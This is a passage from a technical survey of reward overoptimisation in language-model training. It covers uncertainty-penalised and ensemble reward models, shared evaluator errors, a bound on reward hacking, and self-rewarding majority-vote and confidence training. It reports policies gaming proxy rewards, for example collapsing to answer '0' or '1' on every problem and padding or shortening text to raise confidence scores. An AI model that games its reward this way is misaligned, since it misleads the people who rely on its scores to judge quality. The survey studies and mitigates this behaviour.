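|---|---|---|
| Penalised reward | 0.525 | 0.55 |
| Average uncertainty | 0.175 | 0.05 |
| Quality, if the bold answer is worth 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Gap in that case | 0.175 | 0.05 |
| Quality, if the bold answer is worth 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Gap in that case | 0.025 | 0.05 |

If the evaluator's mean score for each answer equals its true quality, moving to the safe answer lowers quality by 0.10 but raises the penalised reward by 0.025, so the gap between the two shrinks by 0.125. The evaluator looks more confident, but its mean scores were already accurate for both answers. The VAE examples follow the same pattern.

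If the bold answer really has a quality of 0.50, its mean is 0.30 too high. A policy trained on the mean alone would choose it and end up with a quality of 0.50. The penalty leads the policy to the safe answer instead, and quality rises from 0.55 to 0.60. The average error falls from 0.15 to zero, yet the gap between penalised reward and quality doubles, because the two happened to be equal for the bold answer. Whether the gap shrinks or grows therefore doesn't show whether the policy has improved here.

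The bold answer has the higher penalised reward when k is below 0.8, and the safe answer does when k is above 0.8. If the evaluator's errors are unbiased and Gaussian, with the stated uncertainties as standard deviations, there is about a 26 percent chance that the bold answer is worse than the safe one. Avoiding that risk lowers quality by 0.20 on average, which doesn't seem worthwhile for a single pair of answers.

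A penalty that is large enough for a single answer can be too small when the policy searches many answers and picks the one with the highest score. Suppose there are ten bold answers, all worth 0.50, and the evaluator's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.30. The highest of the ten scores will be about 0.96 on average. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 0.66, which still beats the safe answer's 0.55. The safe answer wins only if k is about 1.45 or more.

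### Ensembles of reward models

Uncertainty estimates most often come from an ensemble of separately trained reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the members' scores: the mean, the lowest score (worst-case optimisation), and the mean minus λ times the variance. If four members score an answer at 0.8 and a fifth scores it at 0.3, the mean is 0.70 and the worst-case reward is 0.30. The variance is 0.04, so with λ at 0.5 the variance-penalised reward is 0.68. Worst-case optimisation avoids over-rewarding an answer as long as at least one member does not overrate it.

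They used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues with open models. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and the proxy reward models between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same 46,000 prompts with different random seeds. Because human annotators often disagree, they also ran a version with 25 percent of the preference labels flipped.

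With best-of-n sampling, up to n = 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30 percent over single reward models with clean labels and by about 75 percent with noisy ones. Optimising the ensemble's mean reward still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, but optimising the worst-member or variance-penalised reward did not. With reinforcement learning, those two rewards reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to stop it, which lowered the gold score considerably.

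Coste and colleagues also tracked the ensemble's disagreement during training. With noisy labels, the variance grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy maximised the mean, but rose only about 20 percent when it maximised the variance-penalised reward. The penalty mostly kept the policy from moving toward answers on which the members disagreed, and did not drive it toward answers the ensemble was surer about than at the start. The gold score also ended higher. This is evidence against the safe-and-bold pattern in this setting, although λ was only 0.1 and a heavier penalty could have behaved differently.

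### One formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from a single expression. They treat the reward r for an answer as a random quantity with distribution p, which could be the spread of the members' scores. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, at a cost of β · KL(Q ‖ p). The lowest total that the adversary can reach is

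reward = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

When β is very large, the penalty on changes prevents any change, and the reward is the mean. As β approaches zero, that penalty disappears and the reward becomes the lowest score. If p is Gaussian, the reward is exactly the mean minus variance/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). Here is how the exact formula and the Gaussian version compare for the five scores above.

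| β | Exact reward | Gaussian version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.678 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.458 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.380 | 0.30 |
| 0.02 | 0.332 | −0.30 |

At small β, the Gaussian version gives a reward far below any ensemble member's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small ensembles, because five members are too few to estimate anything about the distribution beyond its mean and variance. Even the variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71 percent.

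A Bayesian derivation with no adversary gives the same formula with both minus signs changed to plus. In the Gaussian case, the reward is then the mean plus variance/(2β), so uncertainty raises an answer's reward. This happens because the optimal policy weights answers by exp(r/β), which increases more when r is above the mean than it decreases when r is below the mean by the same amount. The justification for a penalty is therefore the worry that optimisation will favour answers the evaluator mistakenly overrates, since probability theory alone doesn't justify one.

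Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's β equal to the coefficient of the policy's KL penalty, which leaves one fewer setting to tune. With Gaussian uncertainties, the safe answer then wins when β is below about 0.22 and the bold one wins when it is above. They acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not be equal. The result also requires the variance to match the evaluator's real uncertainty, and they suggest that a freely tuned λ may have been compensating for variances that did not match it.

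### Mistakes that every member makes

The members of an ensemble can all agree on a wrong reward. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) tested ensembles in reinforcement learning and in choosing among sampled answers. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds generalised better than those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and both beat single reward models. But even the more varied ensembles did not reduce some kinds of reward hacking, because all their members had similar error patterns. Coste and colleagues used the less varied kind of ensemble, with members that differed only in fine-tuning.

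Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what disagreement can and can't measure. Write each judge's error on an answer as c + u, where c is common to all the judges and u is that judge's own, independent of the rest. For J judges,

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

The shared error c affects the mean in full and does not appear in the disagreement at all. Consider two ensembles of five judges in which every judge has an error variance of 0.05:

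| | Var(c) | Var(u) | Disagreement (standard deviation) | Error of the mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared errors | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Independent errors | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The ensemble with less than half the disagreement of the other has twice the error. A lower confidence bound based on disagreement would subtract far too little for the first ensemble and too much for the second.

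Estimating the error that all the judges share requires an outside measure of quality, such as an answer key. The scores alone are not enough, because they would not change if each answer's quality were higher by some amount h(y) and every judge's error on it were lower by the same amount. If the outside measure is noisy, its noise can't be distinguished from shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures with independent errors solve this problem, but truly independent measures are hard to find except in subjects with checkable answers.

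If the judges' errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, a search that picks the best of n answers by mean score will overstate that answer's quality by at most √(2v log n) in expectation, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. The term v bounds the spread of the error in the mean score, including the error the judges share, so adding judges helps only until the shared error dominates. In an audit of four real judges, the panel was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges.

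Another audit used five reward models to choose among 32 solutions, written by a very small language model, to each of 120 school-level maths problems. For 44 of the problems, at least one solution was correct. The plain mean selected a correct solution for 12 problems, and the worst-member and uncertainty-penalised rules each did so for 13. That difference is well within the noise, and the test had too few correct solutions to detect anything but a large advantage. Using five reward models instead of one did help, by about 3 percentage points on average. Most of the ensemble's benefit in this test came from averaging, and penalising disagreement had no visible benefit.

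### Does disagreement track quality?

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained two reward models on the same gold-labelled preferences with different seeds, then correlated the disagreement between them with the gold score. On answers from the starting policy, the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in the gold score. On answers from a policy trained to attack one of the reward models, the correlation was −0.70, so disagreement accounted for about half of the variation.

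Part of the second figure follows from how the attack works. The attacking policy earns reward for answers that the target model scores high and the other model scores low. Both models learned from the gold model's labels, so a low score from the other model is itself evidence of low quality. The attack also can't find answers that both models overrate, a limitation Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge.

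An uncertainty estimate can be sound and still have a correlation of only −0.05 with quality, because it has to track the size of the evaluator's error, which need not be related to quality. In the safe-and-bold example, the more uncertain answer can be the better one. The low correlation means that, among ordinary answers, moving toward agreement does little for quality. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that directly penalising disagreement may only add noise to training while the policy still gives such answers. The penalty becomes useful once the policy reaches strange answers, where overoptimisation does its harm. The same paper uses disagreement to find these strange answers and adds them to the reward model's training data.

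### Reward models that output a distribution

Running five reward models takes a lot of compute, so several groups have tried to estimate uncertainty with one. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a model that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each answer and learns both from ordinary preference pairs. Narrower distributions make the observed preference more probable when the model ranks a pair correctly, and wider ones do when it ranks the pair wrongly, so the model learns to be less certain where it tends to be wrong.

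Each run trained a 3-billion-parameter policy, and GPT-4o-mini compared its answers with GPT-4o's. The table shows each run's highest win rate and the training step at which it occurred. The untrained policy's win rate was 14.6 percent.

| Reward | Highest win rate | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Ensemble mean | 47.0% | 896 |
| Ensemble, worst member | 50.3% | 896 |
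| Ensemble, variance penalty | 47.8% | 896 |
| Probabilistic model with penalty | 54.7% | 960 |

The ensembles delayed the decline but hardly changed the peak. The probabilistic model delayed the decline longer and reached a higher peak. But when Sun and colleagues made its penalty five times as large, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

However, they define an answer's uncertainty as the average overlap between its reward distribution and those of other answers, so subtracting it doesn't give a lower confidence bound. Two equally wide distributions with the same mean have an overlap of 1, but if their means are five standard deviations apart, the overlap is only 0.04. An answer with an absurdly high score therefore counts as nearly certain, unless the model also gives it a very wide distribution. The method may work well in practice, but its reward isn't guaranteed to stay below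 true quality, so the comparison with the ELBO doesn't apply.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calibrates intervals on held-out data so that a chosen share of true rewards falls inside them. When an answer's interval is wide, the method shrinks that answer's influence on the GRPO update rather than subtracting the interval's width from the reward. In the paper's example, a group of four answers has an average score of 9. A padded, repetitive answer scores 20 and a good, concise one scores 8, so ordinary GRPO would push the policy away from the good answer.

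In tests on a dataset of helpfulness ratings, Pan and colleagues' model had an average absolute error of 0.42 on the half of the answers it was most confident about, compared with 0.60 for an ordinary model on a random half. The uncertainty therefore helps identify reliable scores, at least on data like the training data. Pan and colleagues report only offline tests of this kind. They leave to future work a fuller evaluation in policy training and the question of what happens when the policy's answers drift away from the calibration data. Picking the confident half also lowers the measured error without making any individual score more accurate, as the 90/10 mix did in the earlier example.

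*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) gives the clearest account of what caution gains. In its small example, the worst of three options has the noisiest estimate, so it sometimes looks the best. A policy that relied on the estimates alone did worse than picking at random in 39 percent of 1,000 simulations, compared with 0.15 percent for a policy that moved less toward or away from noisy options. The simulation assumes unbiased, independent errors of known variance, so it does not include shared errors.

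They then trained 80 policies with the uncertainty penalty and 80 without it for each of seven combinations of language model and evaluator. For GPT-2, a separate, larger reward model measured quality. The share of policies that scored below the starting policy was 5 percent with the penalty and 29 percent without it. Average quality was 0.34 with the penalty and 0.31 without, which is not a significant difference. The averages didn't differ significantly in the other six combinations either, but the measure of quality there was the midpoint of the range the evaluator gave, which can't reveal the evaluator's mistakes.

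### A bound on improvement over the starting policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives a lower bound that needs no uncertainty estimate for individual answers. The bound uses the correlation r between score and true quality on the starting policy's answers, which need only be positive. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the score has lower true quality than the starting policy.

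For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, the derivation is short. Rescale score and quality so that both have mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting policy's answers. Then

score = r · quality + √(1 − r²) · w

where w is the part of the score that is uncorrelated with quality, also with variance 1. Now take the average over the new policy's answers. The average of w can't exceed √χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the policies, the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1 over the new policy's answers. Rearranging gives

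gain in quality ≥ [gain in score − √((1 − r²) χ²)] / r

with both gains in standard deviations. The earlier example with ordinary, good, and impressive but wrong answers shows how the bound behaves. Under the starting policy in that example, score and quality have a correlation of 0.57.

| | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average score | +0.096 | +0.274 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 1.06 | 13.65 |
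| Lower bound on the change in quality | +0.022 | −0.038 |
| Actual change in quality | +0.028 | −0.035 |

The bound is close to the true value in both cases, and it turns negative when the policy has moved too far. Most of the divergence at β = 0.1 comes from the impressive wrong answers, which have gone from 1 to 35 percent of the total. The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between these percentages, so it penalises the wrong answers much less, which is why Laidlaw and colleagues recommend the chi-squared penalty.

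This bound rules out the loss of quality in the safe-and-bold example, where the gap started at 0.175 and the penalised reward could rise solely because the gap shrank. Before the policy changes, its score gain and divergence are both zero, so the bound is zero and exactly matches the true gain in quality. Any policy that raises the bound above zero must therefore have improved. Exact EM never lowers the likelihood for the same reason, since its E-step makes the ELBO tight before the M-step changes the parameters.

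The theorem assumes that the new policy gives only answers that the starting policy could also have given, and setting the penalty correctly requires knowing r. In the example, a developer who checked 100 answers would have a 37 percent chance of seeing none of the impressive wrong ones. If none appeared, score and quality would match perfectly in the sample, and the developer would estimate r as 1 and set the penalty to zero.

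Laidlaw and colleagues also point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that any policy can achieve a positive bound. For instance, r may be high only because easy prompts get both better answers and higher scores. If the evaluator can't rank answers to the same prompt, its scores can't help improve the policy, since the policy can't choose its prompts.

In the language-model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, a larger reward model stood in for true quality. The starting policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The median score over five runs was 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty. This difference is small compared with the variation between runs, and both figures come from the penalty strength that worked best by the true-quality measure, which a developer wouldn't have. The researchers did not train a policy on the larger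 reward model as a best-case comparison, because they found that a policy could exploit that model too.

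## Models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

The evaluators in the last two sections stayed fixed while the policy changed. Some training methods have no separate evaluator. They score a policy's answers by how often its own samples agree, or by how confident it is in the words it produces, so they need neither an answer key nor human labels. But the policy can then raise its score by changing the standard its answers must meet, much as a VAE's decoder can change the posterior its encoder must match.

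### How a vote becomes a reward

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a policy on mathematics problems. At each training step, the policy writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. A program extracts the final answer from every solution and finds the most common one for each problem. Solutions that end in that answer get a reward of 1, and all others get 0. A reinforcement-learning update then makes the rewarded solutions more probable, and the updated policy writes the solutions for the next step.

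When the vote is right, this reward is the same as one based on an answer key. When the vote is wrong, the reward is 1 too high for every answer that matches it and 1 too low for every correct answer. A developer without an answer key sees only the apparent error, the share of samples that disagree with the vote. This error reaches zero when all the samples agree, even if their answer is wrong.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out how fast this happens. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which usually come from an answer key or a program.) Suppose the policy fully optimises the KL-penalised reward after each vote. If the winning answer has a share p of the samples, the update multiplies the probability of its solutions by exp(1/β) and rescales:

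new share = p · exp(1/β) / (p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

When β is 1, a share of 40 percent becomes 1.087/(1.087 + 0.6), or 64 percent. The table continues the calculation. In its last column, the winning answer is wrong and the correct answer starts with 30 percent of the samples.

| Full updates | Share of winning answer | Apparent error | Accuracy if it is right | Accuracy if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
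| 0 | 40% | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 64% | 36% | 64% | 18% |
| 2 | 83% | 17% | 83% | 8% |
| 3 | 93% | 7% | 93% | 3% |

The share and the apparent error follow the same path whether the answer is right or wrong.

These updates measure the KL penalty from the policy at the latest vote, whereas the standard objective measures it from the original policy. Under the standard objective, the share would stop at 64 percent, because the same answer would keep winning and the optimum would not move. In practice, this penalty restrains the policy only weakly. Shafayat and colleagues set β to 0.001, which multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e^1,000.

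Over many problems, accuracy can still rise a lot. Suppose the winning answer always starts with 40 percent of the samples and is right on 60 percent of the problems. On the rest, the correct answer starts with 20 percent of the samples. Average accuracy is then 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.32. If every vote becomes unanimous, accuracy rises to 0.60. The apparent error falls from 0.60 to zero, but the average signed error (vote reward minus accuracy) grows from 0.08 to 0.40. The vote is still right on the same 60 percent of problems.

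This kind of sharpening helps whenever the most common answer is right more often than a single sample, as Shafayat and colleagues found on three of their test sets. If training on one problem doesn't change the answers to others, accuracy can't rise above that of the initial vote.

### The proof that votes become unanimous

He and colleagues present a theorem that the winning answer's share converges to 100 percent. It assumes that the same answer wins every vote and that its share rises at every step. The second assumption is too weak to guarantee the result, because a share that goes from 40 to 45, 47.5 and 48.75 percent, and so on, rises at every step but never passes 50.

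The proof in their appendix uses a stronger condition, which is enough. Each update must cover at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the full-update value. With α = exp(1/β), and η for the fraction that an update covers, the update multiplies the share of all the other answers by

1 − η · (α − 1)p / (1 + (α − 1)p)

Because p never falls, the term that follows η never drops below its starting value. The other answers therefore lose at least a fixed proportion of their share with each update, so their share goes to zero. The printed proof replaces this term with (α − 1)/α, which is its value at p = 1 and is too large for any smaller p. At β = 1 and p = 0.4, a full update shrinks the other answers' share by 41 percent, while the printed bound gives 63 percent. Their share still goes to zero, but the guaranteed rate is slower than the printed one.

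Whether the same answer always wins depends on how many samples vote. He and colleagues checked this on four problems with 1,024 samples each. The winning answers started with 6.6 to 15.1 percent of the samples, reached 98.5 to 99.8 percent after 50 steps, and never lost a vote. But their ordinary training runs used only eight samples. An answer with a 6.6 percent share is missing from a sample of eight 58 percent of the time, so when the leading answer's share is that small, a different answer could easily win.

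The theorem also assumes that each problem has its own parameters, so it can't explain why a policy would give the same answer to different problems.

### Rewards for confidence

A confidence reward depends on the probabilities the policy gives to each possible next token. Several versions use entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is and is zero when one token has all the probability. He et al. compared four confidence rewards with majority voting and found that training failed in different ways.

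| Reward | What earns a high score | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Final answer matches the most common one | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token distributions far from uniform, measured by KL divergence | Gradual decline |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy of the next-token distributions | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Repetitive text |
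| Probability | High product of the chosen tokens' probabilities | Very short answers |

The arithmetic of the rewards explains the last three failures. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.00003, so a reward based on the product of token probabilities favours short responses. Averaging the log-probabilities instead favours padding. For example, a 100-token solution whose tokens each have a probability of 0.7 has an average log-probability of −0.36. Adding 900 repeated tokens with probabilities of 0.99 raises the average to −0.04 without adding anything to the solution.

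All these rewards strengthen whatever the policy already tends to write. For example, if the reward is the log-probability of the whole response and β is 1, each full update squares every response's probability and rescales. If three responses start at 40, 30 and 30 percent, the leading one rises to 47, 61 and then 83 percent over three updates, whether or not it is correct.

Studies disagree about how stable self-certainty is as a reward. When He and colleagues tuned the settings for each reward separately, self-certainty was one of two that lasted a full pass over the data without collapsing. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that it led to collapse in every combination of model and subject they tried. They used the same training settings throughout, which may explain some of the difference.

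### From parity with the answer key to one answer for everything

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight mathematics model, on three sets of problems: 12,000 from MATH, 919 from past papers of the American competition AIME, and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection taken mainly from a competition-training website. For comparison, they ran the same training with an answer key. They measured accuracy on separate competition problems.

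At its peak, vote training roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy on all three training sets. With MATH and AIME, its best results matched those of answer-key training within statistical uncertainty. With DAPO, it matched answer-key training at first, then peaked after about 400 to 600 steps at around 75 percent of the accuracy that answer-key training eventually reached. Its accuracy then collapsed, while answer-key training kept improving.

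When the model collapsed, the vote reward and the KL divergence from the starting model suddenly jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by the final answer 1. This is an optimum of the objective, since a policy that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. Training on MATH led to a collapse too, but only after more than two passes through the data. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

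He et al. tried to find settings that would prevent this. For each of the five rewards, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO and varied the sampling temperature, the update batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples. Some settings delayed the collapse, but nearly all eventually led to a decline. When they combined the most stable choices, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

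Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with a majority-vote reward, and accuracy rose before collapsing after about 500 steps. At step 846, the policy still correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, and it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel under a driving torque and friction. But it gave 0 as the final answer to both problems, and both responses earned the full reward because every other sample for the same problem also ended in 0. The vote counts only final answers, so the policy could maximise its reward without using its own reasoning.

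Posterior collapse does not necessarily lower a VAE's likelihood, but a policy that gives the same answer to every problem gets right only the problems that have that answer.

Accuracy can also stall without collapsing. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tracked the winning answer's share while Qwen2.5-7B trained on the 2024 AIME problems. The share rose much faster with the vote reward than with the answer key. When it neared its maximum, around step 125, accuracy levelled off too. The table shows accuracy on three test sets after this kind of training. The model trained on the test problems themselves each time, so the answer-key column is a ceiling and not a fair measure of ability.

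| Test set | Before training | Vote reward | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 22.1% | 62.7% |
| AMC | 33.1% | 52.3% | 82.6% |
| MATH500 | 59.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |

Voting improves accuracy, but on AIME it closes only about a quarter of the gap to the ceiling. Yang and colleagues weighted the votes by the model's confidence and made smaller updates on problems where nearly all the answers already agreed. This raised average accuracy by about 2 points.

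Two other remedies change what the policy has to agree with. Shafayat et al. took the votes once, from the starting model, and kept those labels throughout training. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was similar to the best accuracy of ordinary vote training. The labels still contain the starting model's mistakes, but the policy can no longer make a wrong answer count as right by giving it more often. He et al. used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and rewarded the model based on its own judgments of whether its solutions were correct. Checking the arithmetic is much easier than finding a solution. The share of these rewards that matched the truth dipped around step 200 and then recovered to above one half, while accuracy kept rising.

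### What the starting model contributes

The effect of majority-vote training can depend on the model and how it was prepared. Rahman and colleagues found that this training improved a small Qwen model specialised in mathematics but failed with the other models, apart from temporary gains. They then tried several ways of preparing a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Fine-tuning it on worked reasoning made majority-vote training succeed, but fine-tuning it on final solutions to the same problems did not. Training on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text increased the benefit of the worked reasoning.

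He and colleagues turned this dependence into a test of how much a model will gain from reinforcement learning. They trained seven models with vote rewards and recorded the step at which each collapsed, meaning that fewer than 1 percent of its rewards matched those from an answer key. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Models that took longer to collapse gained more from ordinary training with an answer key, and the test used less than a fifth as many tokens as that training. The test's definition of collapse depends on an answer key, although He and colleagues present the test as not needing one.

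### Training on one problem, or on a few

He and colleagues tested how a confidence reward affects individual answers by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH500 problems, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. They tracked the model's greedy answer, which it produces by always picking the most probable token. On 22 problems, training only made the model more confident in its existing answer, whether right or wrong. Two of the other greedy answers changed from wrong to right, and one from right to wrong.

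Training on one problem also affected others. He and colleagues chose six problems on which the model's most confident response was usually wrong, and trained on each alone. The model became more confident in its mistakes on those problems, but its greedy answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. These two were favourable cases because they were the same two that had improved when the model was trained on them directly. The model's most confident responses to them were already mostly correct, so a general increase in confidence was enough to make its greedy answers correct.

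Stability depended heavily on the number of training problems. He and colleagues drew sets of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO and trained on each for 600 steps with vote rewards. Training on 32 or 128 problems was stable. With 512 or more, the vote reward kept rising while its agreement with the answer key collapsed. When they repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did.

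They then chose 32 problems on which the starting model's voted answer was wrong and appeared in more than 40 percent of the samples. After 100 steps, the voted answer was still wrong on every problem, but the votes were becoming unanimous, so the apparent error was approaching zero. The policy's accuracy on two separate competition sets still improved.

He et al. suggest that training on a small set of problems changes the model only locally. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057, about half the value for 512 problems. Shafayat et al. say that once all the samples for a problem agree, they get the same reward and no longer update the model. With 30 or 40 problems, the model soon reaches that point on all of them. Both groups therefore consider vote training safest when the model trains directly on a small set of problems it has to solve.

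### Why wrong votes can still give useful updates

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains how 32 wrong votes could have helped. Each training step adds up the gradients from a whole batch of problems and applies the sum to shared parameters, so a vote on one problem also affects the model's output on others. With 64 or more problems in a batch, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore does little damage unless the errors from many wrong votes point in the same direction.

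The reason is that vectors in unrelated directions partly cancel when added. Suppose that under an answer key each of 256 problems contributes a gradient of length 1, and that the average cosine between two of them is 0.02, close to what Wilson and colleagues measured on Qwen3-4B-Base. Their sum has a length of √(256 × (1 + 255 × 0.02)), or 39.5. If 77 of the votes are wrong, and each adds an error of length 1 in an unrelated direction, the errors add up to a length of only √77, or 8.8, which is 22 percent of the useful signal. With 10,000 problems and the same error rate, the figure would be 4 percent. Errors that share a direction don't shrink relative to the signal in this way, however large the batch.

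To test the idea, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every response, which let them compute the update that any reward would have produced from the same responses. They then estimated the cosine between each update and the one produced by the answer key. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, though sampling error can push estimates above 1. For majority voting, the estimates for five models ranged from 0.997 to 1.013. The next table shows results for several rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

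| Reward | Responses scored wrongly | Cosine with the answer-key update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Answer key, random errors | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Answer key, errors chosen by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Answer key, errors chosen by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Learned reward model | | 0.982 |
| Self-certainty | | 0.902 |

The errors chosen by length penalised the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest wrong ones. With these errors, the update kept almost none of its original direction, whereas random errors at the same rate preserved it. A reward model and a confidence reward also tend to favour the same kind of response on every problem, and their updates deviated measurably from those produced by the answer key.

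Rahman and colleagues found evidence consistent with this account. For some problems, they replaced the answer key's entry with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with up to 70 percent of the entries replaced, but Llama models did worse once half the entries were wrong, so tolerance of wrong entries also depends on the model.

The gradient comparison excludes problems on which every response gets the same score under the answer key. On Qwen3-4B-Base, this removed 92 of the 256 problems in a batch. The policy may never solve some of these, in which case the vote is always wrong and the answer key produces no update. The close match therefore applies only to problems that the policy sometimes solves.

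Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each reward. The starting model's vote was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH500. Vote training corrected 13 of these, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would have, although the training used none of these problems. Training can therefore exceed the ceiling set by the initial vote when problems share parameters.

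Training with the answer key still gave better results than training with votes. On MATH500 as a whole, single-answer accuracy rose by 23.7 points with vote training and 26.2 points with the key. The accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 74.7 to 77.2 percent with vote training and reached 84.5 percent with the key. On the training problems, the average signed error (the vote reward minus true accuracy) stayed at 0.09 to 0.10 with the key but grew from 0.09 to 0.15 with vote training, even as vote training improved the model's answers.

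### Collapse through a shared direction

Twenty steps are too few to reach the collapse that other studies found. Over nine consecutive steps, Wilson and colleagues saw the vote's errors accumulate slightly faster than unrelated errors would, which hints at a problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains how a small shared error could grow until the model gives every problem the same answer.

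In Ding's model, each problem has two possible answers, yes and no, and the log-odds of yes are

z = u + λv

where u belongs to that problem alone, v is common to all the problems, and λ is the strength of its effect. In a language model, v could be a bias toward short answers or toward a particular number. With three samples per vote, training pushes the log-odds by an average of

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

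where p is the probability of yes. The push favours whichever answer leads. It is strongest when the leading answer has a probability of about 79 percent and fades as the vote becomes unanimous.

Suppose half the problems lean 62 to 38 toward yes, and the other half lean toward no by the same amount. Each half pushes v with a strength of 0.058, and the two pushes cancel. Then chance shifts all the log-odds by 0.1 toward yes. The problems that lean toward yes are now at 65 to 35 and push with a strength of 0.067, while those that lean toward no are at 60 to 40 and push back with only 0.047. The net push is toward yes, so the shift grows. If the leading answers had started above 79 percent, the same shift would have weakened the push toward yes and strengthened the push toward no, so the shift would have faded.

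Whether the tilt wins depends on how long the problems stay undecided. With N problems, each one's own parameter receives 1/N of the training signal, while v receives all of it. Adding problems slows down the settling of each individual answer but not the growth of the tilt. Ding's simulations put the critical number of problems at about

N = 2.6 / (λ² · log(0.096/F))

with F measured at the start and 0.096 as its maximum. For λ = 0.1 and an initial lean of 62 to 38, the formula gives 506, and the simulated runs with those values switched from mostly stable to mostly collapsing at about 536.

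This explains why training on small sets is stable. It also fits a result from Shafayat and colleagues, who trained on the easiest third of DAPO, selected either by the starting model's accuracy or by how lopsided its votes were. In both cases, the model went through the data three times without collapsing and reached about the same accuracy as a model trained on all of DAPO with an answer key.

Ding tested the cause directly in a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The task was to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. After brief training with correct labels, the network trained on the majority vote among its own answers. In the ordinary version, collapse was more common when there were more problems to train on and when the starting model was less confident, as in the language-model studies.

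Ding then removed the shared direction. The modified network processes the digits twice, once as given and once with the two halves swapped, and subtracts the second output from the first, which cancels any bias that affects all inputs equally. This version never collapsed. But swapping the halves also reverses the correct answer, so the modification builds knowledge of the task into the network, which could have helped by itself. Ding got more convincing evidence by adding a shared bias back to the modified network. Collapse returned and became more frequent as the bias grew stronger, until nearly every run collapsed at the highest strengths.

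The theory was less successful at predicting individual cases. Ding measured each network before vote training and used a simulation to predict whether most of its runs would collapse. The predictions were right 71 percent of the time, no better than always predicting collapse. They ranked risky cases above safe ones fairly well but underestimated the overall risk of collapse. For one network, the theory predicted that the tilt would not grow, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. One reason for the errors is that the connections between problems change as the network learns.

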